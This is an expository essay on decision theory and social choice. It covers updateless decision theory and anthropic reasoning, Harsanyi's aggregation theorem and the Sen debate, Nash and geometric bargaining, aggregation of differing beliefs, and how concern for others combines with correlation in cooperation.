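An exchange in the LessWrong thread began with the question whether anthropic problems would disappear if theorists understood what follows from supposing that an agent's reasoning has a different output. One contributor said they wouldn't, because if a coin toss decides whether someone will create a copy of him tomorrow, being able to coordinate perfectly with that copy doesn't tell him how to value its well-being.

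Another contributor thought that this sounded like Armstrong's view and disagreed with it, because axiology and decision theory are separate questions. This contributor argued that an agent has one overall utility function, which already includes the value she places on other people and on the state of the world, and that decision theory starts from there. A respondent reconstructed the view as a claim that the choice of an anthropic principle belongs to axiology, so different agents may follow different principles, just as they may want to maximise different things. The respondent partly disagreed with this view, because it seemed unnatural to build values around particular instances of agents when worlds are more basic than agents. The defender of separation then suggested that Armstrong was "mistaking a cool calculation trick as having some deeper meaning", but accepted that axiology matters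 to anthropics where it directly concerns "you".

These positions are closer than they look. If the utility function already records how Beauty feels about her copies, decision theory can take it as given, and the two subjects stay separate. But then a dispute that seemed to be about probability becomes one about the utility function, as in the reconstruction. Whether this move is only a trick depends on whether people have such attitudes. Wei Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, asks where these preferences are supposed to come from. Hardly anyone has a settled view on whether to add or average the gains of her own copies. If Beauty has none, Armstrong's theory can't be used to set a price, whereas a causal thirder who wants money can set one without such a view.

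### Updateless decision theory

The suggestion that worlds are more basic than agents fits what became known as updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai had already proposed on the same forum in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Armstrong calls his own theory the anthropic version of that theory.

An updateless agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each way the whole world might be, and she doesn't revise it when she observes something. She then considers policies, each of which fixes an act for every observation she might make. (Dai's first version chose an act for one observation at a time, and a later version chose the whole policy at once.) For each policy she works out how the history of each possible world would go, including every place in it where a copy of her makes a decision or a predictor works out what she would do. Her utility function gives a number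 to each complete history. The score of a policy is

Σ P(*w*) × U(history of *w* if she follows the policy),

where the sum runs over the possible worlds *w*. She picks the policy with the highest score and performs the act that it prescribes for what she has actually seen.

Dai illustrates the theory with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands tails, he gives her 10,000 dollars, but only if he predicts that she would have paid after heads. Suppose she starts with 100 dollars. A policy of paying leaves her with nothing after heads and 10,100 dollars after tails, an average of 5,050. A policy of refusing leaves her with 100 dollars either way. So the updateless agent pays, even when she has seen the coin land heads. An agent who updates on seeing heads refuses, because paying would then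 only lose her 100 dollars.

Observations still matter to the agent, because a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. If she has to predict the colours of balls drawn from an urn of five red and five white, her best policy is to base each prediction on the balls that remain, as ordinary updating recommends. Dai's theory has the same gap as the functional rule, because Dai simply assumes that the agent has some reliable intuition about what would follow if her reasoning had a different output.

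Under this theory, Sleeping Beauty has only two policies, to buy or not to buy, because she makes only one kind of observation, that she has woken up. The prior probability of heads is 1/2. If her utility for a history is the total of the gains in it, she will pay up to 2/3, and if it is the average, she will pay up to 1/2. She never needs to assign a probability to its being Monday. She also avoids losing to the bookie with the coloured rooms, because a policy of accepting the waking bet has an expected value of 1/2 × (−7) + 1/2 × 4 = −1.5, so she declines it.

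### Values that refer to "me"

The utility function in this theory applies to complete histories, and a complete history doesn't indicate which person in it is "me". Dai pointed out that this excludes egoistic values, which are very common. Suppose you are about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. If you are an egoist who cares about both of your future selves, you now hope it will choose the 2 units. But if the copy is an egoist too, it will take the 1 unit, because it won't feel the other's pleasure.

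An updateless agent can't have values that change in this way. Both copies have the same utility function over the same histories, so they agree about which history is best. The function may give more weight to one copy's pleasure, but only by identifying her with a description, such as "the copy in the left-hand room", so the copy on the right would also want the one on the left to have the pleasure. To represent two egoists, the function would need a second input, U(*h*, *i*), where *h* is the history and *i* marks the person in it doing the valuing.

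Normative independence fails here, because the rule allows a utility function that values paperclips or the good of everyone, but not one that values what most people would call looking after themselves. This restriction is much more serious than the one from Schwarz's paradox, which ruled out only desires about what decision theory recommends, and few people have those.

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai considered three ways to design a selfish agent. It could value its own perceptions. It could have a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of itself. Or it could start out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same one. Agents of the first and third kinds refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, although beforehand they would have wanted to be agents that pay, so they have a reason to redesign themselves.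 The second design is stable, but people aren't born with descriptions of themselves in their brains.

One response is to give up values that refer to oneself. A commenter on Dai's 2023 essay argued that it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about your copies, so anyone who doesn't is to that extent irrational. The commenter compared such a person to someone whose impatience leads her to plan to save tomorrow and then spend the money when tomorrow comes. In both cases, the commenter argued, a person's different selves disagree, and rational selves would negotiate until they agreed. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies this kind of stability in artificial agents, using several versions of updateless decision theory to examine when agents keep their properties over time.

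The argument from commitment has the same weakness as Gauthier's. If you didn't bind yourself before the copying, your copy may have no reason to give up its unit of pleasure. If a machine created the copies from nothing, no earlier self could have made the commitment, so the argument has to rest on what such a self would have wanted.

Wanting stable values needn't make an agent less selfish, either. Once the copy in the left-hand room knows where it is, it can replace "me" with "the copy in the left-hand room" in its utility function, fix that function permanently, and then follow the updateless rule. It will still take the 1 unit. Dai calls this freezing one's values, and contrasts it with rewinding them to what they were before some observation changed them. An agent that rewinds to a time before its first observation is no longer selfish at all. The updateless rule doesn't specify which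 moment's values to use, so an agent has to decide this before it can apply the rule.

The other response is to keep such values and give up the rule. An egoist can reason causally, update on what she observes and let U(*h*, *i*) depend on which copy she turns out to be. She will sometimes regret that she can't bind her later selves, and she would change herself if she could, but causal reasoners already face the same problem in the hitchhiker case. Dai suggests that this response might be justified because people may value having a way of deciding that isn't too alien to them. He doesn't choose between freezing, rewinding and keeping the old rule, and in 2023 he was no longer sure that the updateless approach was on the right track.

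Causal and updateless theorists disagree about more than how much to care about copies. Under the updateless rule, each twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma should cooperate even if she is wholly selfish, with a utility function that refers to her by name.

The first response is most persuasive if the copies are a single agent, since an agent who works against herself seems to be making a mistake. If they are two agents, the charge of irrationality fails. Two strangers who each want the last seat on a train disagree about which outcome is better, but neither is inconsistent. Whether a copy is more like a later self or a stranger depends partly on personal identity and partly on whom it makes sense to care for, and the updateless rule can't settle it.

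## Combining several people's interests into one choice

Suppose a guard has to give the last seat on a train to one of two strangers. Each stranger can rank the outcomes from her own point of view, but the guard needs a ranking that takes account of both. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem about rankings of this kind. He assumed that each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. It follows that the group's utility for an outcome *x* is a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

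U(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*) + *b*

The weights can all be positive if the group also prefers whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody.

Two coin tosses show why the utilities have to be added. Let (1, 0) stand for an outcome with a utility of 1 for the first person and 0 for the second. One toss leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the other leads to (1, 1) or (0, 0). Each person has an expected utility of 1/2 in both tosses, so everyone is indifferent and the group must be too. The group also scores a toss by averaging, so

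U(1, 0) + U(0, 1) = U(1, 1) + U(0, 0).

If we set U(0, 0) at 0, helping both people is worth as much as helping the first plus helping the second. For a similar reason, the value of each benefit is proportional to its size. Both people are indifferent between a sure outcome of (*p*, 0) and a gamble that yields (1, 0) with probability *p* and (0, 0) otherwise, so the group must be indifferent too, which means U(*p*, 0) = *p* × U(1, 0).

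Egalitarians would object to the comparison of the two tosses. The first toss always leaves the two people equally well off and the second never does, so egalitarians may think the first is better even though neither person has any reason of their own to prefer it.

Harsanyi's conditions are about gambles, but his conclusion also applies when nobody faces any risk. A planner who knows exactly what every policy will do must still add up utilities. If the conditions are correct, a premise about choosing under risk determines the form of a theory of overall good, so decision theory and axiology are not normatively independent. Small departures from the conditions don't change much. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a group that almost respects its members' unanimous preferences must follow something close to a weighted sum of their utilities.

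In Harsanyi's second argument, an impartial observer ranks societies as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in them. Suppose one society has two people with utilities of 100 and 0, and another has two people with utilities of 40 each. An observer who maximises expected utility prefers the unequal society, because its expected utility is 50 rather than 40. John Rawls thought that someone in her position should look at the worst outcome, which is 0 in the unequal society and 40 in the equal one, so she would prefer the equal society. An observer with Buchak's risk function *p*² would also prefer it, because she would value the unequal society at 25 and the equal one at 40. These observers agree on how good each life is, but their different decision rules lead them to disagree about which society is more just.

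Neither argument settles the weights. Because the unit of a person's utilities is arbitrary, doubling them all describes her equally well but doubles her influence on the sum. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, remove this freedom by giving each person's worst alternative a utility of 0 and her best a utility of 1. The result then depends on which alternatives the scale covers. In an example they discuss, one policy gives four children 1,001 toys each and lets a fifth child die of an illness. The other gives the four children 1,000 toys each, and the fifth recovers. If the scale covers only these two policies, the first gives each of the four children a utility of 1 and the fifth 0, and the second reverses these utilities, so letting the child die wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also covers possible outcomes in which each of the other children dies,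 losing one toy barely lowers their utilities, and saving the fifth child wins by nearly 5 to 4. Peitler and Schlag give axioms for both kinds of scale. Choosing between them requires deciding which comparisons matter, and the axioms of expected utility don't determine that.

### What the utilities measure

Utilitarians hold that one outcome is better than another if it contains more well-being in total. Harsanyi thought his theorem proved them right, given its conditions. Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem represent how people rank gambles and need not measure how well their lives go. The economist John Weymark made the objection precise.

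Suppose two people's utilities are the square roots of their well-being, as in the example of the two medical treatments. A policy that gives them lives worth 100 and 0 has a total utility of 10 + 0 = 10. A policy that gives each of them a life worth 36 has a total utility of 6 + 6 = 12. With equal weights, the group prefers the equal policy, although it produces 72 units of well-being rather than 100. This ranking satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions, but it gives extra weight to the badly off, which utilitarians refuse to do.

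According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to accept Sen's critique without examining it further, and those who worked with utilitarian models made little effort to answer it. Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted to act as a utilitarian while refusing to use the word. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, grants that this missed Sen's point but thinks Harsanyi was right anyway. She argues that before decision theory, people could say that one life was better than another, but the claim that one improvement in well-being was twice as large as another had no determinate meaning. There were several ways to make the idea exact, and Harsanyi chose the one that uses gambles. On this view he didn't confuse utility with well-being, because there was not yet an exact quantity of well-being that utility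 could be mistaken for.

Sen believed that welfare numbers could have a meaning that doesn't come from choices between gambles. In a dialogue he wrote, one character asks what his opponent's welfare numbers stand for if they don't come from such choices. The opponent answers that they reflect his own views of how well off people are and how large the gaps between them are. Greaves replies that being willing to use numbers in this way doesn't guarantee that they mean anything definite. She also rejects the opposite view, that a quantity has meaning only if someone can say how to measure it.

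If Greaves is right, utilitarianism wasn't fully separable in concept from decision theory, because nobody could state it exactly without saying how to weigh risks. But if Sen is right, the two are separable in concept, and Harsanyi's theorem does nothing to resolve the dispute between utilitarians and their rivals. Weymark (2005) conceded in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* that Broome and Mathias Risse had noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think it justified Harsanyi's interpretation.

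Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, supposes that people do have a separate measure of how strong an improvement is. Charles Harvey proved a theorem for this measure that parallels Harsanyi's. If the group regards two changes as equally large whenever everyone does, its ranking must follow a weighted sum of the members' strengths of improvement. A group can rarely satisfy the conditions of both theorems, although they look harmless. In the square-root example, the sum of utilities favours 36 each, while the sum of well-being favours 100 and 0. Hosoya proves that, under some mild further conditions, a group can satisfy both only if each person's two measures coincide. He concludes that at least one of Harsanyi's conditions is much stronger than it looks. This supports Sen against anyone who regards those conditions as mere consistency, but someone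 who doubts that the separate measure exists can ignore the result.

### Fairness and the coin toss

Harsanyi's most disputed condition is that the group's own preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, in particular the independence axiom. According to this axiom, *A* is at least as good as *B* exactly when a gamble that yields *A* with probability *p* and *C* otherwise is at least as good as the same gamble with *B* in place of *A*. Both gambles give the same chance of *C*, so it shouldn't affect the comparison. People who make the usual choices between Allais's gambles violate the axiom, because they care about what happens on the other 89 tickets.

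The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a fair-minded group should violate it too. Suppose the guard can give the seat to the first stranger, with utilities of (1, 0), to the second, with utilities of (0, 1), or to the winner of a coin toss. If he adds up utilities, each of these scores 1, so he is indifferent. Many people think that he should toss the coin, since each stranger then has an equal chance. But an expected utility maximiser can never strictly prefer a toss to both of its possible results, because the utility of the toss is their average. (Buchak's cautious agents can't either, since they never score a gamble above its best outcome.)

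The guard would prefer the toss if he multiplied the strangers' expected utilities instead of adding them. Giving the seat straight to either stranger scores 1 × 0 = 0, while tossing the coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The mathematician John Nash proposed this product in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems. As *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) puts it, the solution picks whichever available agreement maximises the product of the players' utilities. The players measure these utilities from what each would get if they failed to agree, so for two players the quantity is

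(EU₁ − *d*₁) × (EU₂ − *d*₂),

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the utilities of having no agreement. Doubling one player's utilities doubles every product and leaves the choice unchanged, so Nash's method doesn't require a common unit. It does require a zero point for each player. A sum has the opposite needs, since adding a constant to one person's utilities changes nothing but doubling them may change the choice.

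In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) argues that we are drawn to the coin toss for reasons compatible with expected utility. People care about how others treat them, so losing a public toss may hurt less than seeing the seat go straight to somebody else. A toss is also an obvious way to break a tie when the guard is indifferent, and it stops a biased guard from favouring a friend. To set these reasons aside, Peitler asks us to imagine an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret, and he doubts that we would still give up the axioms for that toss. He adds that the American Arbitration Association asks its arbitrators for fair decisions, and that they decide clearly for one party in more than 94.5% of cases.

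The figure is weak evidence, because an arbitrator usually has to work out which party is in the right, whereas neither stranger has a better claim to the seat. The secret toss is a better test, but it doesn't settle the matter. People who think each stranger is owed a real chance will say that a secret toss provides one, while those who agree with Peitler that fairness consists in giving everybody's interests equal consideration will see no point in it.

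If the strangers themselves care about the toss, the guard can keep the axioms by treating a seat won in a fair toss as a different outcome from a seat he simply hands over, much as the polite guest distinguishes a slice of cake from the largest slice on the plate. If only the guard cares, this conflicts with Harsanyi's other condition, which requires him to be indifferent whenever all the strangers are. Each stranger is indifferent between an outcome that follows a toss and the same outcome without one, so the guard must be too, and the toss has no extra value. A guard who values fairness for its own sake therefore has to give up either independence or this condition.

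### Geometric rationality

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant gives up independence. He proposes what he calls geometric rationality, on which a group of people should maximise

G = EU₁^*w*₁ × EU₂^*w*₂ × … × EUₙ^*w*ₙ.

Each person's expected utility is an ordinary average over possible outcomes, measured from a zero point chosen so that it is never negative. The exponents are weights that add to 1, so G is a geometric average over people. With equal weights, G gives the same ranking as Nash's product. With all the weight on one person, G is that person's expected utility, so ordinary expected utility theory is a special case of Garrabrant's theory. If two people value money linearly and have 100 dollars to divide, maximizing G divides it in proportion to their weights, whereas a weighted sum of their utilities is either highest when one person gets everything or the same for every division.

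Garrabrant presents this as a reconciliation of utilitarians with egalitarians. His utilitarian maximises the average of people's expected utilities, and his egalitarian maximises the lowest one. Both need a common scale for different people's utilities, and he sees no obvious way to find one. But if everyone has a weight and a zero point, the group can randomise between options, and some option gives everyone more than zero, then at least one rescaling of the utilities makes the utilitarian and the egalitarian both choose the option that maximises G.

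Suppose Alice and Bob have equal weights and are choosing a holiday together.

| Holiday | Alice | Bob | Product | Alice, rescaled | Bob, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Mountains | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Lake | 6 | 2 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

On the original scale, the utilitarian chooses the beach, which has the highest total utility, 10. The egalitarian prefers a lottery that gives the mountains a chance of 4/7 and the lake 3/7, because it gives Alice and Bob an expected utility of 2.57 each. The product of their utilities is highest for the lake. If we divide Alice's utilities by 6 and Bob's by 2, the lake gives each of them 1. The utilitarian now chooses the lake because its total of 2 is the highest, and the egalitarian chooses it because no lottery over the three holidays gives both people more than 1.

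The general proof rescales everyone's utilities in the same way, so that the option with the highest G gives each person a utility of 1. Maximising G is the same as maximising the average logarithm of people's expected utilities, and near 1 the logarithm rises at the same rate as the utility itself. So if mixing in a little of another option raised the average utility above 1, it would also raise the average logarithm, and the original option would not have had the highest G. Since the average utility can't exceed 1, the lowest can't either.

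The agreement is less impressive than it sounds because it depends on the scale chosen in the proof. A utilitarian who believes that a beach holiday would do Alice more good than any holiday would do Bob has no reason to divide Alice's utilities by 6. The method suits people who think such comparisons are meaningless or who can't agree on them.

The zero points need a justification too. If they represent what each person would get without an agreement, they depend on what people can do to each other. On Gauthier's island, Big beats Little every day. If Little's zero point includes those beatings, ending them counts as a gain for Little, and Big can demand something in return. Choosing the zero points on moral grounds instead requires a judgement about what people are entitled to, and Garrabrant himself doubts that anyone can cleanly set aside game-theoretic reasons for satisfying other people's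 goals.

### Atlanta, Boston or California

Garrabrant defends his rejection of independence with a story about a married couple. Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob wants to live in Boston, and Bob's preference is stronger. They think there is an 80% chance that Bob will be offered his ideal job in California next week. Alice likes California about as much as Boston. The following utilities fit the story.

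| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Boston | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| California | 4 | 10 | 40 |

If California were not a possibility, the couple would choose Boston. As it is, they have to plan for the case in which the offer doesn't come. If they plan on Boston, Alice's expected utility is 4 and Bob's is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, with a product of 36. If they plan on Atlanta, Alice's is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4 and Bob's is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, with a product of 36.96. They choose Atlanta, since Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed their preference, which the independence axiom forbids.

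This seems to let someone exploit them. When the offer fails to arrive, a stranger proposes to let them go to Boston for a small fee. If they compare only the cities that remain, Boston is better by 20 to 12, so they pay. They end up paying for the plan they rejected, which they could have had for free.

Garrabrant replies that the couple would refuse the stranger's offer. They chose a policy that was fair given everything that might have happened, and Bob was still fortunate to have had an 80% chance of a possibility that didn't come about. They resemble the updateless agent who pays the predictor after seeing the coin land heads, and the resolute chooser who keeps to her plan. So the case for a fair scoring rule depends on whether people are bound by their plans. Garrabrant also says that the couple should go to Atlanta even if they had never discussed what to do without the job, because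 that is what they would have agreed to do. Bob could then object, as Carlsmith did to Gauthier, that an agreement he never made doesn't bind him.

Critics have suggested two ways to treat the couple fairly without giving up the axiom. One is to include more in the outcomes. If Bob has promised Alice Atlanta, the couple are choosing between Atlanta and a Boston in which Bob has let Alice down. Or their joint utility function could value Atlanta more highly when Bob has had a chance of California and lost it. This removes the inconsistency, but someone still has to decide how much more to value Atlanta. The natural way is to ask what would be fair, which is the question Garrabrant's formula was meant to answer.

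The other suggestion is that Bob should compensate Alice. Suppose they go to Boston if the offer fails, and Bob then does enough for Alice there to move 2.5 units of utility from himself to her. Alice gets 6.5 in Boston instead of 6 in Atlanta, and Bob gets 2.5 instead of 2, so both are better off than under the plan Garrabrant recommends. Garrabrant agrees that people who can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate should maximise the sum and then compensate whoever loses. He chose a large decision because he thinks couples often can't compensate a partner for living in the wrong city. His case for geometric averages is therefore strongest for goods that people can't divide or compensate each other for.

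Some critics also deny that the couple has preferences. On their view, Alice and Bob each have preferences but share only a procedure for making decisions, which can be fair or unfair but needn't be consistent in the way a person's preferences should be. Garrabrant thinks a single person also has to balance competing desires, so he asks why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple doesn't.

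### A merger that one side would refuse

Wei Dai noticed a similar problem when he imagined two AIs deciding whether to merge. One wants to turn at least 60% of the accessible universe into paperclips, and the other wants to turn at least 60% into staples. Each has a utility of 1 if it reaches its goal and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for example by fighting a destructive war or by taking half the universe each.

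Two AIs, one that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to make staples, might agree to build a new AI that maximises the sum of their utilities, and hand over their resources to it. Suppose the new AI would have a 95% chance of success if it made paperclips and a 94% chance if it made staples. It would make only paperclips. If the staple-maker can foresee this, it will refuse the agreement. Changing the weights doesn't help, because a weighted sum always favours one goal completely unless the weights produce an exact tie. Both AIs satisfy the axioms of expected utility, but they can't both accept a successor that satisfies those axioms by adding up their utilities.

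The usual answer is to toss a coin first. The two AIs place their resources under joint control, toss a coin they both trust, and build an AI that maximises only the winner's utility. The paperclip-maker then has a 47.5% chance of success and the staple-maker 47%. The coin needn't be fair. If the staple-maker expected a 30% chance of winning a war, it would accept any coin that gave it a better chance than that. The AI they build is an ordinary expected utility maximiser, and only the agreement to toss the coin departs from expected utility maximisation. The loser must be unable to back out after the toss, or the agreement will fail for the same reason as the hitchhiker's promise.

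Peitler's own solution to bargaining problems comes close to permitting this. It assigns each party a utility of 0 for no agreement and 1 for its best option, then maximises the sum. Paperclips and staples tie at 1 each, so the AIs may toss a coin. But if making paperclips gave the staple-maker even 1% of what it wants, the totals would be 1.01 and 1, and the merged AI would always make paperclips. Maximising Nash's product instead would change the chances only slightly, to 50.5% for paperclips and 49.5% for staples. Parties who must both consent have a good reason to prefer the product, but an impartial planner who wants to do as much good as possible may not have that reason.

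### When people's beliefs differ

Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. If they don't, even a unanimous preference can be a poor guide. Dietrich (2021) illustrates this in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* with two gentlemen considering a duel. The first has a utility of 1 for winning and −5 for losing, and the second has 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Both have 0 if they don't fight. Each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning. The first man's expected utility for the duel is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 and the second man's is 0.85, so both want to fight.

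Suppose a friend decides whether the two men should duel by averaging their utilities and, separately, their beliefs. The average utility is 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does, and the average belief gives each man an even chance. The duel's expected utility is then 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.75, so the friend forbids it even though both men want to fight. They agree to fight only because they disagree about who will win. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity.

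No method of averaging avoids the conflict in general. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered groups that form their beliefs only from their members' beliefs and their values only from their members' values. They proved that if such a group must adopt any belief that all its members share, and must never choose an option when everybody prefers another, then one member dictates the group's beliefs. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* summarises related results that he published in 1995. Under some technical assumptions, an observer who maximises expected utility and follows the experts whenever they all strictly prefer one option to another must let one of them dictate. If the observer must also follow them when some prefer an option and the others are indifferent, no ranking of the options meets these conditions unless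 the experts have the same probabilities or the same utilities.

Later work has found that vaguer beliefs don't remove the problem. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows people to regard many probability distributions as more or less plausible. A planner who respects unanimous preferences must still ignore somebody unless there is one distribution that everyone considers most plausible, so even a very small disagreement can cause the problem. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes two politicians who consider the same range of probabilities and both support a reform. Their agreement is spurious, because if we average their tastes, the status quo is better at every probability in the range.

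One response is to respect unanimity only when it doesn't depend on a disagreement about facts. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proved that, with a restriction of this kind, a group can average both its members' utilities and their beliefs. Dietrich found that this makes the group inconsistent over time. In his version of the story, the second man may win either because he is stronger or because he has a better weapon. The first man gives these possibilities probabilities of 5% and 10%, and the second man gives them 15% and 70%. Both then learn that the weapons are equal. If the friend averages their original beliefs and then updates on the news, he gives the first man an 83% chance of winning, and the duel scores 0.08. If each man updates first and the friend then averages their beliefs, he gives the first man a 72% chance, and the duel scores −0.19.

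Dietrich removes the inconsistency by using a geometric average for beliefs. The friend multiplies the two men's probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. He then gives the first man about an 80% chance after the news, whether he averages before or after taking the news into account. Dietrich proves that, given a few mild conditions, a group that revises its beliefs correctly must combine utilities by a weighted sum and beliefs by a weighted geometric average. For this result, he requires the group to respect unanimous preferences only when its members share all their beliefs.

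### Weights that follow the evidence

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, keep the requirement of unanimity and drop the separate averages. They consider people who jointly build an agent, such as a robot or a company. These people want the agent to follow a policy that can't be made better for one of them without making it worse for another, with each person judging by her own beliefs.

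In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each has a utility of 30 for the whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets a utility of 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each has an expected utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

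A robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights can't give them both 27. If Alice's share of the total weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, it always halves the cake, and if her share is outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour. Critch and Russell prove that the robot has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that she gave to what the robot has since observed. For the cake, it should maximise

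*w*<sub>A</sub> × P<sub>A</sub>(colour) × U<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub> × P<sub>B</sub>(colour) × U<sub>B</sub>.

Suppose the weights start at 1/2 each and the cake is red. They become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob, a ratio of nine to one. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, halving it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, and giving it to Bob scores 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, so the robot gives it to Alice. If Alice had been only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, the weights would have become 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for her and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for him. Halving the cake would then score 10 and giving it to Alice 9, so the robot would halve it. They would both want this, since a bet at those odds is worth only 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each of them, less than the 20 they get from half the cake.

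If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's. If their beliefs differ, whoever predicts better gains influence over the agent, as if the two had made a bet. Critch and Russell hope that policies like this will make states more willing to share a powerful AI system than to race each other to build one. They note that the parties must still be willing to honour the agreement after one of them loses the bet. They also assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Otherwise Bob might treat Alice's confidence as evidence and change his mind before they made an agreement.

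The two parties' consent doesn't make the bet good for them overall. It leaves them with a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, whereas halving the cake gives them 40. A planner who compares their utilities directly and adds them up would halve the cake, and wouldn't need a view on how likely red is. The duel raises the same conflict between respecting what people want and promoting their good. Someone who needs Alice and Bob's agreement to build the robot has to offer them the bet, but a parent dividing the cake between two children doesn't.

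Alice and Bob each have definite beliefs and values, but the robot that serves them both has only the products of probabilities and utilities. We could describe it as assigning equal probability to red and green, and giving Alice's interests nine times the weight of Bob's when the cake is red and the reverse when it is green. We could also describe it as 90% sure of red, with utilities for red and green cakes adjusted to produce the same choices. Mongin found that his paradox disappears if the group's utilities may vary freely with the state of the world, but that the group's probabilities then become indeterminate, like those of the walker who might value money more in the rain.

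## Caring about others and cooperating with them: the risk of counting twice

Two parties can merge their interests without caring about each other, but most people care at least a little about those they deal with. A woman who helps her neighbour mend his roof may want him to stay dry. She may also expect that if she helps, he and others who think as she does are more likely to help her. Both are reasons to help, but if she adds them up carelessly, she can count part of the benefit twice.

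Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, distinguishes three altruistic attitudes. An altruist can care about another person's welfare, judged by her own standard. She can cooperate with him, which for Ngo means caring about his ability to reach his goals, whatever they are. Or she can defer to him and do as he says. Ngo thinks that care is mainly appropriate towards those much less capable than oneself, such as animals, infants and future people. Cooperation is appropriate towards people of roughly equal power, and deference towards those who are more capable and have earned trust.

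Each attitude causes trouble on its own. A person who attends only to others' welfare will often clash with them, because they also want things other than welfare, disagree with her about what welfare is and can't be sure of her motives. A person who attends only to others' goals reaches odd conclusions about the future, since the easiest way to ensure that people achieve their goals is to create people who want very little. A person who defers too readily may obey a cult leader.

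Ngo then asks whether principles such as honesty belong in the utility function or in the strategy. People seem to value honesty for its own sake, perhaps because evolution had no more reliable way to make them cooperate. Similarly, love may be a strategy for building stronger relationships, yet most people would still want it to exist if it stopped being useful. However, hardly anyone wants to maximise the amount of honesty in the universe. It also seems to Ngo that someone who values cooperation for itself and also pursues it because it is useful is double-counting.

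The point about honesty is weak, because a person can disvalue her own lies without wanting to maximise everyone's honesty. Double-counting is a more serious worry, but having two reasons for an act is not a mistake in itself. A man who cycles to work because he enjoys it and because it saves the bus fare should count both. Ngo's own compromise also leaves him with two reasons. He values the welfare of everyone who exists or might exist, and the agency of those who already exist, and he treats cooperation as a means to these ends, so he has to know how much the reasons overlap.

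### Adding concern to correlation

The donation game is a simple case with an exact answer. Helping costs *c* and gives the other player *b*. A concern weight of *a* is enough on its own to make a player help if *ab* > *c*, and a correlation of *r* is enough on its own if *rb* > *c*. When a player has both, (*a* + *r*)*b* > *c* does not guarantee that they will help.

This is too generous. If she helps, the other player becomes likelier to help by *r*, so her own expected payoff changes by *rb* − *c*. His changes by *b* − *rc*, because he receives her help but is also likelier to bear the cost of helping her. She cares about his payoff with weight *a*, so her expected utility changes by

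(*rb* − *c*) + *a*(*b* − *rc*) = (*a* + *r*)*b* − (1 + *ar*)*c*.

She therefore helps if

*c*/*b* < (*a* + *r*)/(1 + *ar*).

Suppose *a* and *r* are both 0.5 and the benefit is 10. She should help at any cost below 8, but simply adding the weights implies that she should help at any cost below 10. At a cost of 9, her own expected payoff falls by 4 and his rises by 5.5, which is worth 2.75 to her, so she should refuse. The simple sum is wrong because it ignores the cost to him of helping her. At a cost of 7, neither reason would be enough alone, since each is worth only 5, but together they leave her 1.25 better off by helping.

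If she cares about him as much as about herself, *a* is 1 and the limit is 1 whatever the correlation. She already helps whenever helping raises the total, and the correlation can only make the gain larger. Likewise, if the correlation is perfect, caring about him makes no difference to whether she helps.

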